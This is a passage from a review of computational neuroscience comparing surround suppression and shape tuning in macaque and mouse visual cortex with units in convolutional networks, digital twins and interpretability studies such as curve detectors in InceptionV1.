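The surround suppressed V2 neurons' responses to noise more than their responses to the matched texture, so the difference between the two grew with image size. The average modulation index rose from 0.08 when the image just covered the classical receptive field to 0.18 at the largest size. A surround that responds only to orientation and stripe width would suppress both responses equally.

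Weaker suppression is only part of the reason, because some neurons with no surround suppression also preferred texture much more strongly in large images than in small ones. Ziemba and colleagues also showed rings of texture and noise that barely reached the receptive field. Neurons responded weakly to these rings but clearly preferred texture. They propose that V2 neurons have a facilitatory zone, wider than the classical receptive field, that responds to the higher-order structure of textures. With large images, the preference for texture kept rising after the first response, and about 10 to 20 milliseconds later it exceeded the preference measured with small images. This delay is similar to that of suppression and suggests that horizontal connections or feedback are involved.

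V4 neurons also respond less when a texture extends beyond the classical receptive field, a reduction some physiologists call de-texturization. Pan and colleagues tested the networks with the experimental design used in V2, because the V2 result was the one that divisive models of V1 could not explain. They synthesised 225 textures from 15 photographs, made matching noise images, and chose for each unit the five textures with the highest modulation index. They then measured size-tuning curves for texture and noise.

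In most middle and late layers, noise suppressed the units more than texture did, as in V2. One sentence in the paper's results section states the opposite, but the heading, the averaged curves, the comparison of individual units and the discussion all indicate that noise suppresses more. DeForge, Pan and Schwartz (2022) had already reported an effect in the same direction at a conference, in *Brain-like visual surround suppression in generic CNNs*. AlexNet's first layer and VGG16's fourth did not show the effect.

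Pan and colleagues suggest that a network trained to name objects learns to suppress noise because noise contains no information about the category. The selection of textures may account for some of the difference in suppression between texture and noise. If the two evoke similar responses at small sizes, then choosing the textures whose responses most exceed those to noise in large images also selects the textures for which enlarging the image reduces the response to noise more. Ziemba and colleagues chose their textures in much the same way, and they point out that their measures of texture preference and suppression share a term.

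The networks also failed to reproduce the largest difference in the V2 data, which was that gratings suppressed neurons far more than either textures or noise did. Pan and colleagues think that a network might need some form of contrast normalization, since the gratings in the V2 experiment had full contrast and strong contrast increases suppression. A feedforward network can produce the same ordering of noise and texture as V2, but it has no second wave of input that could correspond to the delayed part of V2's texture preference.

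### Position, contrast and subtraction

The networks fail most obviously to reproduce how suppression in V1 depends on the layout of the surround. Pan and colleagues placed two patches in the surround, as the physiologists had done, and moved them around the centre. The patches' position had a statistically significant effect in some layers, but the effect was small compared with that in V1. With perpendicular patches, suppression in most layers was strongest at the ends of the receptive field, whereas in V1 it is strongest on the flanks. No individual unit they examined had the V1 pattern.

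They suggest that the networks may not capture how edges in natural scenes continue across space, or that classifying objects may not require this knowledge. Models of V1 that learn which centre and surround responses tend to vary together do capture this geometry. This is one reason why Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz added this kind of normalization to AlexNet's second layer, and why other groups have added recurrent connections, feedback or attention. The toy model doesn't capture this geometry either, because its surround gives a pattern the same weight wherever the pattern lies.

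The second failure is that most layers do not reproduce the effect of contrast on size tuning in V1, where the peak shifts towards larger diameters at low contrast. Pan and colleagues measured size-tuning curves again at 17 per cent of the normal contrast. Only the eighth layer of VGG16 had a significant shift in this direction, and in some later layers the peak moved significantly towards smaller diameters.

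The arithmetic of these networks makes the V1 pattern hard to produce. If the constants that each filter adds were zero and the network represented the grey background as zero, halving the contrast would halve the output of every unit, because weighted sums, rectification and max pooling all scale in proportion to their input. Size-tuning curves would halve in height, but their peaks would stay at the same size. The constants in real networks are not zero, so peaks do move, but nothing in the arithmetic shifts them all towards larger sizes. In the divisive model of V1, the surround weakens faster than the centre as contrast falls, which shifts the peak to larger sizes. Pan and colleagues also suspect that rectification, which has no upper limit, is responsible, and suggest that a saturating response might behave more like V1.

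Third, suppression in the networks looks more like subtraction than division. The researchers kept the surround at full contrast, varied the contrast of the centre, and fitted two models to the responses with the surround present. In the first model, the surround subtracts a fixed amount from the response, with a floor at zero. In the second, it divides the response by a fixed number. If the centre alone evokes 10 at high contrast and 4 at low contrast, subtracting 3 leaves 7 and 1, while dividing by 2 leaves 5 and 2. Subtraction therefore reduces weak responses by a much larger proportion than strong ones.

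Subtraction fitted better in most layers, most clearly in the early ones. The toy model predicts this, since input 1 equals the strength of the pattern in the centre minus 0.8, which is 0.2 at full strength and zero at 80 per cent strength. In V1, however, the subtractive model fitted worst. Pan and colleagues do not think suppression in the networks is purely subtractive, because stacking several layers can produce other forms, and they leave the exact form open.

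This difference matters even when a unit and a neuron give the same results in grating tests. Both may respond least when centre and surround match at high contrast, but as the contrast of the centre falls, the unit loses its response altogether while the neuron keeps a fraction of it. An experiment at a single contrast would not distinguish them.

### Whether a unit has a classical receptive field

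On average, the units responded weakly to a surround grating alone, regardless of its orientation. Pan and colleagues consider this reasonably analogous to the silent surround of V1. Some units, however, responded clearly to the surround alone, and for these the boundary between centre and surround has little meaning.

Receptive fields in the cortex do not have a sharp boundary either. More than half of the V1 neurons in the 2002 measurements responded to a ring outside the summation field. In *Stimulus-specificity of surround-induced responses in primary visual cortex*, Cuevas and colleagues studied mouse V1. A reviewer of that study attributed some of the confusion about surrounds to differences between laboratories in species, contrast, stimulus size and layout.

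The physiologists nonetheless guarded better against overlap. They measured both diameters and started the surround stimulus at the larger one. Pan and colleagues started it just 2 pixels outside the edge of the summation field, because the stricter rule would have left many units with very little surround. Their surround stimuli are therefore more likely to include part of the region that excites the unit.

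Such overlap could explain one of the main results. Cavanaugh and colleagues argue that suppression can seem to follow the centre's orientation even if the orientation preferences of both regions are fixed. Suppose the centre holds a grating 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A surround grating at the preferred orientation removes 4 spikes per second through the suppressive region, but it also spills onto the edge of the excitatory region and adds 3, for a net loss of 1. A surround that matches the tilted centre removes only 3 but adds nothing, for a net loss of 3. The matching surround therefore looks more suppressive, although the suppressive region still prefers the original orientation.

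Pan and colleagues objected that this explanation doesn't account for why the effect in their units is stronger in higher layers. The objection is partly convincing, and the toy model shows that rectification can make the surround follow the centre without any overlap. But overlap and rectification can both act in the same unit, and only an experiment with a stricter border between centre and surround would separate their effects. The colour swaps used the same border, so they have the same weakness.

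A network unit's surround also stops at the edge of its theoretical receptive field, which affects how layers match V1. At 35 pixels per degree, VGG's fifth layer predicted V1 responses best, but its units cover just 24 pixels. That is enough for a V1 neuron's classical receptive field but not for its surround. Cavanaugh and colleagues' average surround near the centre of gaze, 2.5 degrees, would be about 88 pixels wide at this scale. VGG16 reaches that width only in its tenth layer, where the strength of suppression came closest to V1, but units there respond to complex patterns and have little orientation selectivity. At this scale, no layer of VGG16 has units with both the centre and the surround of a V1 neuron.

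*Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) reports that feedforward networks trained on neural recordings instead of object categories also show suppression when a grating extends beyond the centre. Their receptive fields can be as wide as the data require, so they need not share the limitation that rules out VGG16's early layers, whose fields are too small to cover the surround.

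## Networks fitted to recordings and what they need to capture the surround

A digital twin is a network trained on the recorded responses of particular neurons. It predicts each neuron's response to an image, so researchers can test far more images on it than on an animal. The three-layer network that Cadena and colleagues trained on 166 V1 neurons was already a digital twin in this sense.

### How researchers train a twin

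Most digital twins have a shared core, which is a stack of convolutional layers that turns the image into feature maps, and one readout per neuron. Each readout takes a weighted sum of those maps, then applies a step that keeps the predicted firing rate positive. Training adjusts the core and readouts together to bring the predicted responses closer to the recorded ones. Because all the neurons share the core, each neuron adds data for learning the same filters.

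Modelers usually keep the readout small. Many twins give each neuron one set of weights for positions in the image and another for feature maps, and multiply the two. For a layer with 256 maps of 10 by 10 units, this takes 356 weights per neuron instead of 25,600.

To measure the error, many researchers use a formula that suits spike counts:

error = predicted rate − recorded count × log(predicted rate)

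Suppose a neuron fires 4 spikes. A prediction of 2 gives an error of −0.77, a prediction of 8 gives −0.32, and the correct prediction of 4 gives −1.55, the lowest possible value.

In a network trained only on images, the filters come from learning to recognize objects, and the recordings set only the readout. In a twin, the recordings shape the filters too, though there are intermediate cases. For its ConvNeXt-based twin of macaque V1, one group started from a layer trained on photographs and adjusted it to the recordings. For V4, the group left the pretrained layers of a ResNet-50 unchanged and fitted only the readouts, which amounts to the usual regression. For mouse cortex, it trained the whole network on the recordings.

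A network trained to recognise objects in photographs develops surround effects if they improve recognition, whereas a network trained from scratch on recordings develops them if they improve its predictions of the neurons' responses. Whether they do depends on the images shown during the recordings. Cadena and colleagues showed small images briefly, so surround effects would do little to improve predictions of their data.

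### Normalization and recurrence

The model with learned divisive normalization closed about half the gap to the best convolutional network on Cadena and colleagues' neurons. It divides each unit's activity by a weighted sum of the activity of units with the same receptive field, so the division cannot bring in anything from the surround. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) reports that cross-orientation suppression, the drop in response when a perpendicular grating is laid over the preferred one, was more common in this model than in a three-layer network trained on the same responses.

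Recurrent connections can. Zhang, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction*, added a layer whose units receive input from their neighbours as well as from the layer below. The network processes the same still image for several steps, and in simplified form each step computes:

activity now = rectified (filtered input + weighted activity of neighbours one step earlier)

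A unit's neighbours are the units within a 3 by 3 patch, in all feature maps, so its activity reflects a slightly larger part of the image with each step. A recurrent layer has about as many weights as two ordinary ones, so the researchers compared each recurrent network with a feedforward network that had two convolutional layers in place of each recurrent layer. They trained at least 288 feedforward networks on each of three data sets and matched each one with 24 recurrent versions. The gains below are for the best-performing kinds of recurrent network.

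| Recordings | Neurons | Images | Image width | Time per image | Gain with a quarter of the training data | Gain with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadena and colleagues' V1 data | 115 | 7,250 | about the classical receptive field | 60 ms | small | small |
| Wide and short (V1 and V2) | 79 | 8,000 | 8 degrees | 47 ms | 6.5% | 2% |
| Wide and long (V1 and V2) | 34 | 2,250 | 10 degrees | 500 ms | 11% | 5% |

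Zhang and colleagues infer that recurrence helps most when the surround has both the space and the time to affect the response. The effect of time is less certain than the table suggests, because the gain from recurrence also grows when data are scarce. The gain was 5 per cent with the full training set for long presentations (1,400 images) and 6.5 per cent with a quarter of the training set for short presentations (1,280 images). Longer viewing therefore had no visible advantage when the numbers of images were nearly equal. The amount of data does not as easily explain the difference between wide and small images, since the gain for small images was small throughout.

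Networks that predicted the response from only their last step got worse as the number of steps grew. Networks that predicted a response at every step and averaged the predictions got better, probably because the experimenters had also averaged the neurons' responses over time.

The researchers then tested units in the recurrent layer with bars and gratings of increasing size. Many V1 neurons show end-stopping: they respond less once a bar exceeds a preferred length. In one version of the network, trained on the wide and long recordings, the average unit showed end-stopping and surround suppression. Its response to a grating also began with a burst and then settled at a lower level, as in the cortex. The researchers had trained the network only to predict each neuron's average response to natural images. The other three versions each lacked at least one of the effects.

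Both size effects were missing when Zhang and colleagues trained the same version on Cadena and colleagues' small images, so the model seems to need recordings that contain surround effects. The effects were also missing at the first step, before the neighbours' activity arrives, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recurrent connections produce them.

The evidence from the first step is weaker than it looks, because the size of the receptive field changes along with the recurrence. The filters below the recurrent layer are 9 pixels wide and those leading into it are 3, so a unit's theoretical receptive field is 11 pixels wide at the first step. Each further step adds 2 pixels, giving 23 after seven steps. The average unit preferred a stimulus of about 9 pixels, or 1.2 degrees, so at the first step it had almost no room for a surround. A feedforward network with a 23-pixel receptive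 field, trained on the same recordings, would have separated the effect of receptive field size from that of recurrence.

The strength of the suppression was close to that in real V1 neurons, but the researchers had chosen a grating contrast of 30 per cent partly because it gave the closest match. They also left out the 20 to 40 per cent of units that did not keep responding to the stimuli.

### Attention and the strongest responses

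Self-attention, the core operation in language models, connects every position in the image directly to every other, whereas a recurrent layer passes information about the surround from neighbour to neighbour. For each position, the network compares the features there with the features everywhere else, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average across positions. If the similarities for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights depend on the image, so the surround can have a strong influence in one photograph and almost none in another, as in the flexible normalization model of V1.

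*Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* tested this on calcium imaging from two awake macaques. The researchers recorded 302 V1 neurons in one monkey as it viewed 34,000 natural images and 299 in the other as it viewed 49,000, with 500 milliseconds per image. They fitted a separate network to each neuron. The baseline had four convolutional layers and a readout that covered the whole image. The attention version added an attention layer after the second convolution and used slightly fewer feature maps to keep the number of weights about equal. A third network received only the central 13 pixels, a little under one degree and roughly the size of the classical receptive field.

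The researchers scored each network by its correlation with the responses and by how well it predicted the strongest ones. For the second score, they took the ten test images (1 per cent) that excited the neuron most and counted how many of them the network predicted would excite it at least as much as the weakest of the ten.

| Network | Correlation, monkey 1 | Correlation, monkey 2 | Strongest responses captured, monkey 1 | Strongest responses captured, monkey 2 |
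|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 0.393 | 0.477 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Baseline with attention | 0.416 | 0.491 | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Centre only | 0.420 | 0.496 | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Centre only, with attention | 0.414 | 0.486 | 0.7% | 3.4% |

The network that left out the surround had the highest correlation in both monkeys, though its lead over the attention network was within the margin of error. It was much worse than the attention network at predicting the strongest responses, and even the attention network captured only about one in ten of them. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the images drove a typical neuron above half its maximum, so a correlation over all images depends mostly on weak responses. A fitted network can therefore leave out the surround and still look like the best model of V1.

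Adding attention to the centre-only network made it slightly worse. The researchers suspected that the network could not learn the centre and the surround at once through such a narrow readout, so they fixed the filters for the centre first, then trained the attention layer, and finally let the readout use the whole image. In one version trained this way, the correlation rose to 0.430 in the first monkey and stayed about the same (0.494) in the second. Training in stages also made the central position dominate the prediction, as the classical receptive field does in a real neuron. When the researchers trained all the parts together, the readout weights were spread evenly across the image, but the network predicted nearly as well. Prediction scores therefore hardly constrain how a network combines information from the centre and surround.

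Surround suppression appeared in both the attention network and the feedforward baseline, although neither was trained on gratings. It therefore requires neither attention nor recurrence, at least in a network with a large training set and a readout that covers the whole image.

They also compared both networks with a seven-step recurrent network on the second monkey's data. With all the images, the recurrent network had the lowest correlation (0.435, against 0.474 for the baseline and 0.498 for attention). With an eighth of the images, it had the highest (0.291, against 0.260 and 0.272). With a quarter, attention had the highest correlation, and the recurrent network did best only on the strongest responses. Recurrence thus seems to help when recordings are scarce, but not when they are plentiful.

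### Inhibition and V1 circuitry built in by hand

A more direct approach is to build inhibition into the twin, as Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) did for mouse V1 in *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, using 161 neurons from one animal and 91 from another. The baseline was a network with two convolutional layers. After the first layer, the researchers blurred each feature map over a 5 by 5 patch to get a surround signal. One version subtracted this signal from each unit's activity, and another divided the activity by the signal plus a constant. The strength of both operations could change during training.

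With the starting values, a unit with an activity of 5 has a blurred signal of about 0.8 if all its neighbours are silent, and 5 if they all have an activity of 5 too.

| Neighbours | Blurred signal | After subtraction | After division (constant of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silent | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.46 |
| All at 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |

When activity is uniform, subtraction removes the whole response, while division removes only about a quarter of it. This may explain why subtraction produced surround suppression in more of the model neurons than division did. Division still produced more surround suppression than the baseline. Both networks predicted responses to new images about as well as the baseline. Subtraction improved the correlation modestly but significantly (p = 0.008), and division did not improve it. When the network already had batch normalization, subtraction lowered the correlation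 slightly. Division made cross-orientation suppression more common than in the baseline, while subtraction, if anything, made it rarer.

Deng and colleagues fitted the networks only to responses to natural images and did not train them directly to show suppression. The suppression came from a part of the network that they had added to produce it. They counted how many model neurons were suppressed but did not compare the count with size tuning measured in the same mice, so more suppression need not mean a more accurate model.

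Pogoncheff and colleagues built several known features of V1 into a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet rather than fitting it to recordings. They used Brain-Score to measure how well one early layer predicted V1 recordings and how closely the surround effects of its units matched those of macaque neurons. A perfect match on either measure scores 1.

| Feature added to ResNet-50 | Prediction of V1 responses | Match with V1 surround effects |
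|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | 0.820 |
| Filters with an excitatory centre and inhibitory surround | 0.304 | 0.773 |
| Separate weights at each position | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Divisive normalization over space and feature maps | 0.271 | 0.860 |
| Normalization by units with different preferences | 0.274 | 0.852 |
| Magnified centre of the visual field | 0.370 | 0.664 |

Cortical magnification, which copies the way V1 devotes more of its area to the centre of gaze, improved prediction the most but gave the worst match with surround effects. Both kinds of normalization tended to do the opposite. Surround scores varied by up to 0.08 across three training runs, which is enough to account for the gains from normalization but not the drop from magnification. Filters designed to imitate a centre and surround lowered the match, contrary to what Pogoncheff and colleagues expected, and helped only after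 adversarial training.

Other researchers added surround connections to improve object recognition and did not compare the result with neurons. Hasani, Soleymani Baghshah and Aghajan, in *Surround Modulation*, applied a fixed pattern of excitation and inhibition to half the feature maps in a network's first layer. The network's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories rose from 41.0 to 43.8 per cent, and it was much more robust to unfamiliar lighting. Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, trained a network's lateral connections without labels, which made it more robust to noisy images. Units with similar preferences came to excite each other, although in V1 a surround that resembles the centre usually suppresses the response.

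### Predictions tested in animals

The tests of surround suppression described so far took place in the models. To check a twin's prediction, experimenters have to show the images to the animal. In a closed-loop experiment, they record from neurons, train a twin on the recordings, use it to design new images, and then show those images to the animal while recording from the same neurons.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment on mouse V1, neurons tended to respond more when the surround continued the pattern in the centre, as natural images do, and less when it disrupted the pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the rule from grating experiments that a surround similar to the centre suppresses the response most, and Pan and colleagues' image-trained networks followed that rule. Networks trained on images and networks fitted to recordings therefore make different predictions about natural patterns,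 and the mouse experiment supports the fitted networks. Macaque neurons may behave differently.

The ConvNeXt-based twin comes from a project that mapped what excites and inhibits neurons in macaque V1 and V4 and in three mouse visual areas. The researchers ranked each neuron's predicted responses to as many as 1.2 million photographs to find the images that activated it most and least. For the macaque neurons, they also altered a noise image step by step to maximize or minimize the predicted response. They studied only suppression from within the classical receptive field, so the results provide little evidence about the surround.

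Many neurons in both species fire even when the screen is grey, so an image can lower their firing rate. For these neurons, the least activating images had as much structure as the most activating ones. In V1, the two kinds of image differed in several ways at once, including orientation, stripe width and texture. A simulated simple cell was least active for a shifted version of its preferred pattern, while no pattern consistently suppressed a simulated complex cell. In V4, an image's similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images explained 23 per cent of the variance in predicted responses for neurons that fire to a grey screen, and 13 per cent for neurons that respond to very few images.

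The researchers checked the twin against real neurons using photographs from the test set, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For neurons with a high resting rate, the photograph that the twin ranked lowest did reduce firing below the resting level. For neurons that respond to few images, the twin identified the photograph that evoked the strongest response but not the weakest, since most images evoke almost no response. The researchers did not show the synthetic images to the monkeys. They tested these images on a second, independently trained network, and its predictions agreed with those of the first. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect the quirks of one network, but both networks could share a bias from the recordings they were trained on. Earlier closed-loop experiments in mice and macaques had confirmed that images designed to excite a neuron do so, but few experimenters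 have tested images designed to suppress one.

### Where surround effects arise in the cortex

None of these tests shows which cortical connections produce the surround's influence. Anatomy provides some evidence, because different kinds of input to V1 end in different layers. Input from the LGN arrives mainly in layer 4C, in the middle of the cortex, while horizontal connections within V1 and feedback from higher areas avoid that layer and end mostly above and below it. Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*. If the surround acts through horizontal connections or feedback, its signals should travel from the outer layers towards the middle, opposite to the direction in which the first response spreads.

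The researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at once with probes that passed through all the layers, at four sites in two anaesthetised macaques. They tested border ownership with squares 8 degrees wide, placed so that one edge lay on the neurons' receptive fields and the rest of the square lay on one side or the other. The two images were identical within an area of 8 by 16 degrees around the receptive field, so the information that distinguished them had to come from far outside the receptive field.

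Of the 621 neurons, 133 (21 per cent) responded differently to the two images, and neurons at the same site tended to prefer the same side. The share was as high in layer 4C (23 per cent) as in other layers. Horizontal and feedback connections largely avoid layer 4C, so the signal probably reaches it through other layers.

Zhu and colleagues traced the signals by measuring how often one neuron's spikes came a few milliseconds before or after another's. If neuron A regularly fires just before neuron B, signals may be passing from A to B, although a shared input that reaches A sooner would produce the same pattern. The timing between the middle and outer layers differed between the squares and small gratings inside the receptive field. The border-ownership effect was stronger when a larger share of signals flowed from the outer layers to the middle.

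These results support a role for horizontal connections or feedback, but they can't separate the two, because both end in the same layers. Distance gives a further clue, since the common view, summarised by Hasani and colleagues, is that horizontal connections account for most suppression from the near surround, while feedback reaches further out. Border ownership is also a different effect from surround suppression, and Angelucci and colleagues attribute part of surround suppression to feedforward input from the LGN.

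A feedforward twin can reproduce surround suppression without identifying the circuit behind it. The twin predicts a neuron's average response to a still image. Apart from noise and the animal's state, that average depends only on the image, whatever circuit produces it, and a large enough feedforward network can approximate the relation. Zhang and colleagues showed a version of this by rewriting their recurrent networks as sets of feedforward paths that share weights, with each extra recurrent step adding a longer path. Across many settings, the rewritten networks' prediction scores closely tracked those of the originals (a correlation of 0.88). Removing the shortest paths hurt prediction most for small images, while slightly longer paths mattered more for wide ones. The benefit of recurrence may therefore come from an efficient arrangement of shared weights, whether or not the cortex uses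 the same loops.

To distinguish the circuits, researchers need measurements beyond average firing rates, such as the currents into a V1 cell or the delay of orientation-tuned suppression. A twin fitted to responses millisecond by millisecond would have to reproduce that delay, which would count against networks that process the image in a single pass. Silencing feedback to V1 during the recording would be a stronger test, because a twin with separate horizontal and feedback connections would have to predict which part of the suppression disappears.

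## Shape-tuned units, V4 and the circuits behind them

Researchers can read every weight in a network, unlike in the cortex, so they can check whether a label borrowed from physiology, such as "tuned for curvature", describes what a unit computes. V4 suits this test because many of its neurons respond to the shape of an object's outline, and physiologists have a simple model of this tuning.

### Testing AlexNet with V4's shapes

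Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with 362 images that physiologists had earlier shown to awake macaques while recording from 109 V4 neurons. The images show 51 simple closed shapes, each at up to eight rotations. The researchers tested the central unit of each feature map and every unit in the three fully connected layers at the top, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below. This gave 22,096 units, counting the output of each operation separately.

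The shapes were 32 pixels wide, small enough to fit inside the theoretical receptive fields of every layer except the first, but 13 per cent of the units gave no response to any shape and 7 per cent responded to only one. Mapping receptive fields with these shapes would have found none for the units that gave no response, although each has a theoretical receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues excluded units whose response sparseness fell outside the range of the recorded V4 neurons.

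The physiologists' model describes a shape by points along its outline. Each point has a curvature, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp tip, and an angular position around the shape's centre. The model predicts:

response = scale × largest value, over all outline points, of (curvature match × position match)

Each match is a bell curve that equals 1 at the preferred value. One V4 neuron preferred a curvature of 1.0 at an angle of 180 degrees (the left side of the shape), with curve widths of 0.39 for curvature and 23 degrees for angle. A sharp tip on the left gives a value of 1. If the tip points 45 degrees away, the position match falls to 0.15. A gentler bulge on the left, with a curvature of 0.5, gives 0.44. The model takes the largest value, so only the best-matching point on the outline counts.

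For each unit, the researchers tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, 65,536 combinations in all, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. To check that trying so many combinations would not fit even random responses well, they repeated the fit after shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes. The correlation was below 0.07 for 99 per cent of units with the shuffled responses, but above 0.07 for 99 per cent with the real ones.

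Pospisil and colleagues compared the whole distributions of model fits for neurons and units, rather than setting a threshold for calling a unit V4-like. The median V4 neuron had a correlation of 0.48 with its best curvature model, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variance in its responses. The medians for AlexNet's second to eighth layers were somewhat higher and rose modestly with depth. But a network's responses contain no noise, and after a correction for trial-to-trial noise in the neurons' responses, V4's median was higher than that of any layer. The best neuron (0.80) also had a slightly better fit than the best unit (0.78).

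### Keeping the same preference at different positions

A V4 neuron also tends to prefer the same shapes wherever they appear in its receptive field. If three shapes evoke responses of 4, 2 and 0 at the centre and 2, 1 and 0 at another position, the neuron has kept its preference, and the two sets of responses have a correlation of 1. If the responses at the second position are instead 0, 1 and 2, their total is still 3, but the preference has reversed and the correlation is −1.

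Pospisil and colleagues generalised this correlation to many positions:

invariance score = sum of covariances over all pairs of positions ÷ sum of products of standard deviations over the same pairs

This score gives less weight to positions where the unit responds weakly than an average of the correlations would. The comparison data came from recordings of 39 other V4 neurons, each tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions.

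The network's early layers scored poorly on this measure. Unit 113 of the second layer fitted the curvature model nearly as well as any unit in the network. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall activity was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but its ranking of the shapes was unrelated to its ranking at the centre. Only the fifth to eighth layers had median scores that roughly matched or exceeded V4's. The unit that came closest to V4 on both measures was in the seventh layer.

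In the reviews that *eLife* published alongside *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, one reviewer argued that neither the shape tuning nor its tolerance to shifts in position was surprising, because any workable visual system needs to represent object borders and convolutional networks tolerate shifts by design. But the design alone doesn't explain the tolerance, because in an untrained AlexNet, which has the same architecture, hardly any unit in the top three layers reached the median invariance score of the trained units. Convolution copies a unit to every position, but each copy responds only to its own part of the image. For a single unit to tolerate shifts, it has to combine copies from the layer below with suitable weights, which the network learns in training.

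The untrained network also fitted the curvature model worse. About 14 per cent of its units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in V4 and the trained network. The reviewer's first point is harder to answer. If any system that learns to recognise objects comes to respond to their borders, the match may reflect the statistics of images more than any likeness between AlexNet and V4. Pospisil and colleagues explain the agreement between two such different systems in much the same way.

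### The photographs behind the curvature label

The shapes are artificial, so the researchers next looked for the natural images that drove the best-fitting units. They took the ten units in each of the top seven layers that came closest to V4 on both measures, and ran 50,000 photographs through the network. They then traced each strong response back through the connections that contributed most to it, to find the part of the photograph that caused it. The table gives examples.

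| Unit | Fit to curvature model | Invariance score | Images that drove it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, unit 113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Layer 3, unit 156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Layer 4, unit 203 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
| Layer 5, unit 144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| Layer 7, unit 3591 | 0.78 | 0.89 | Starfish and upright ears |
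| Layer 8, unit 433 | 0.70 | 0.91 | Bathing caps |

The units have similar fits to the curvature model but respond to very different things. According to the model, unit 113 prefers a sharp tip at the upper left of an object. In photographs, it responds to lines at one orientation and is suppressed by lines running across them. The shapes with a tip at the upper left happen to have long edges at that preferred orientation. Other second-layer units respond as strongly to lines in a bedspread or a chair cushion as to the edge of an object.

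The units that best fit the label "shape-tuned" are in the third to fifth layers, where the strongest responses often came from parts of an object's border. In the top layers, shape is only part of what drives a unit. The best photograph evoked about twice the response of the best shape in layers 2 to 4, four to five times in layers 6 and 7, and more than eight times in layer 8. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the top units combine shape with texture, colour and background. The "bathing cap" unit, for example, prefers shapes with rounded tops, but "tuned for convex curvature" describes it poorly.

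The same question applies to V4. A recording session is too short to show a neuron 50,000 photographs, so a neuron that seems to prefer a tip at one angle might also need a particular texture or colour, as the researchers note. They also tested whether single AlexNet units could replace the curvature model in predicting the responses of V4 neurons. On held-out shapes, the curvature model did better for 56 neurons and the best AlexNet unit for 53. Only 21 of these differences were significant, and they were split 11 to 10. The units' median correlation with what the curvature model left unexplained was only 0.29, so the two mostly explain the same part of the responses.

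The curvature model has five easily interpreted parameters, but it can't take a photograph as input because someone must first measure the shape's outline. The network unit works on any image, but it has many more weights and its label may be wrong.

### Stimulus sets and the map of V4

The choice of stimuli has misled physiologists too. Some V4 neurons that seemed tuned for the shape of object boundaries turned out to respond best when the shapes were moderately blurred. The shapes shown to AlexNet don't vary in blur, so they could not have revealed such a preference. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* argues more generally that experiments that vary only a few stimulus dimensions may miss important aspects of what V4 does.

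A digital twin lets researchers test several laboratories' stimulus sets on the same patch of cortex. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a twin trained on calcium imaging from three macaques viewing photographs. It predicts the activity of 3,048 small sites in V4, each containing about 100 neurons. They showed it the outline shapes used on AlexNet, photographs of textures, and about 30,000 images of three-dimensional objects and flat controls with the same outlines. Previously, one laboratory had compared shape with texture, and another had separately compared solid with flat.

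In the twin, sites that prefer outline shapes over textures also tend to prefer shaded, solid objects, while sites that prefer textures tend to prefer flat surfaces. The correlation between a site's preference for texture and its preference for solid objects averaged −0.59 across five lighting directions, and was −0.65 when the objects had textured surfaces. Sites with the same preference formed clusters that alternated across the cortex. This fits with *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, which imaged two macaques and found patches that favour curves and others that favour corners.

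The labels of individual sites are less stable. About a quarter of the sites (787 of 3,048) switched between solid and flat when Bian and colleagues changed the objects from plain shading to textured surfaces. One site was labelled strongly flat-preferring, with an index of −0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the label came from differences among weak responses. Its responses to all the solid and flat shapes lay between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for its preferred photographs, which were rich in texture. Bian and colleagues did not show the new stimuli to monkeys, and a twin trained on photographs may predict responses to isolated grey objects less accurately.

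### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers who study networks for their own sake have used the physiologists' methods and have also traced units' preferences to their weights. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each unit prefers curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations.

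The researchers used an optimization program to find the image that activates each unit most, and it was always a curve. This method could have missed a second preference at lower activations, so they examined how one unit, number 379, responded to ordinary photographs. It fires at only 11 per cent of image positions, and strong responses are rare. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and patches with no curve. When the unit fired strongly, the patch almost always contained a curve, but most of its weak responses were to patches he had not labelled as curves.

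To decide how much the weak responses matter, the researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 at nine positions, 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere, weak responses contribute 9 of its total output of 29. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and when they traced the responses back to the previous layer, they did find faint curves in many of the "unrelated" patches. Still, 55 per cent is modest for a unit that they describe as having a single function.

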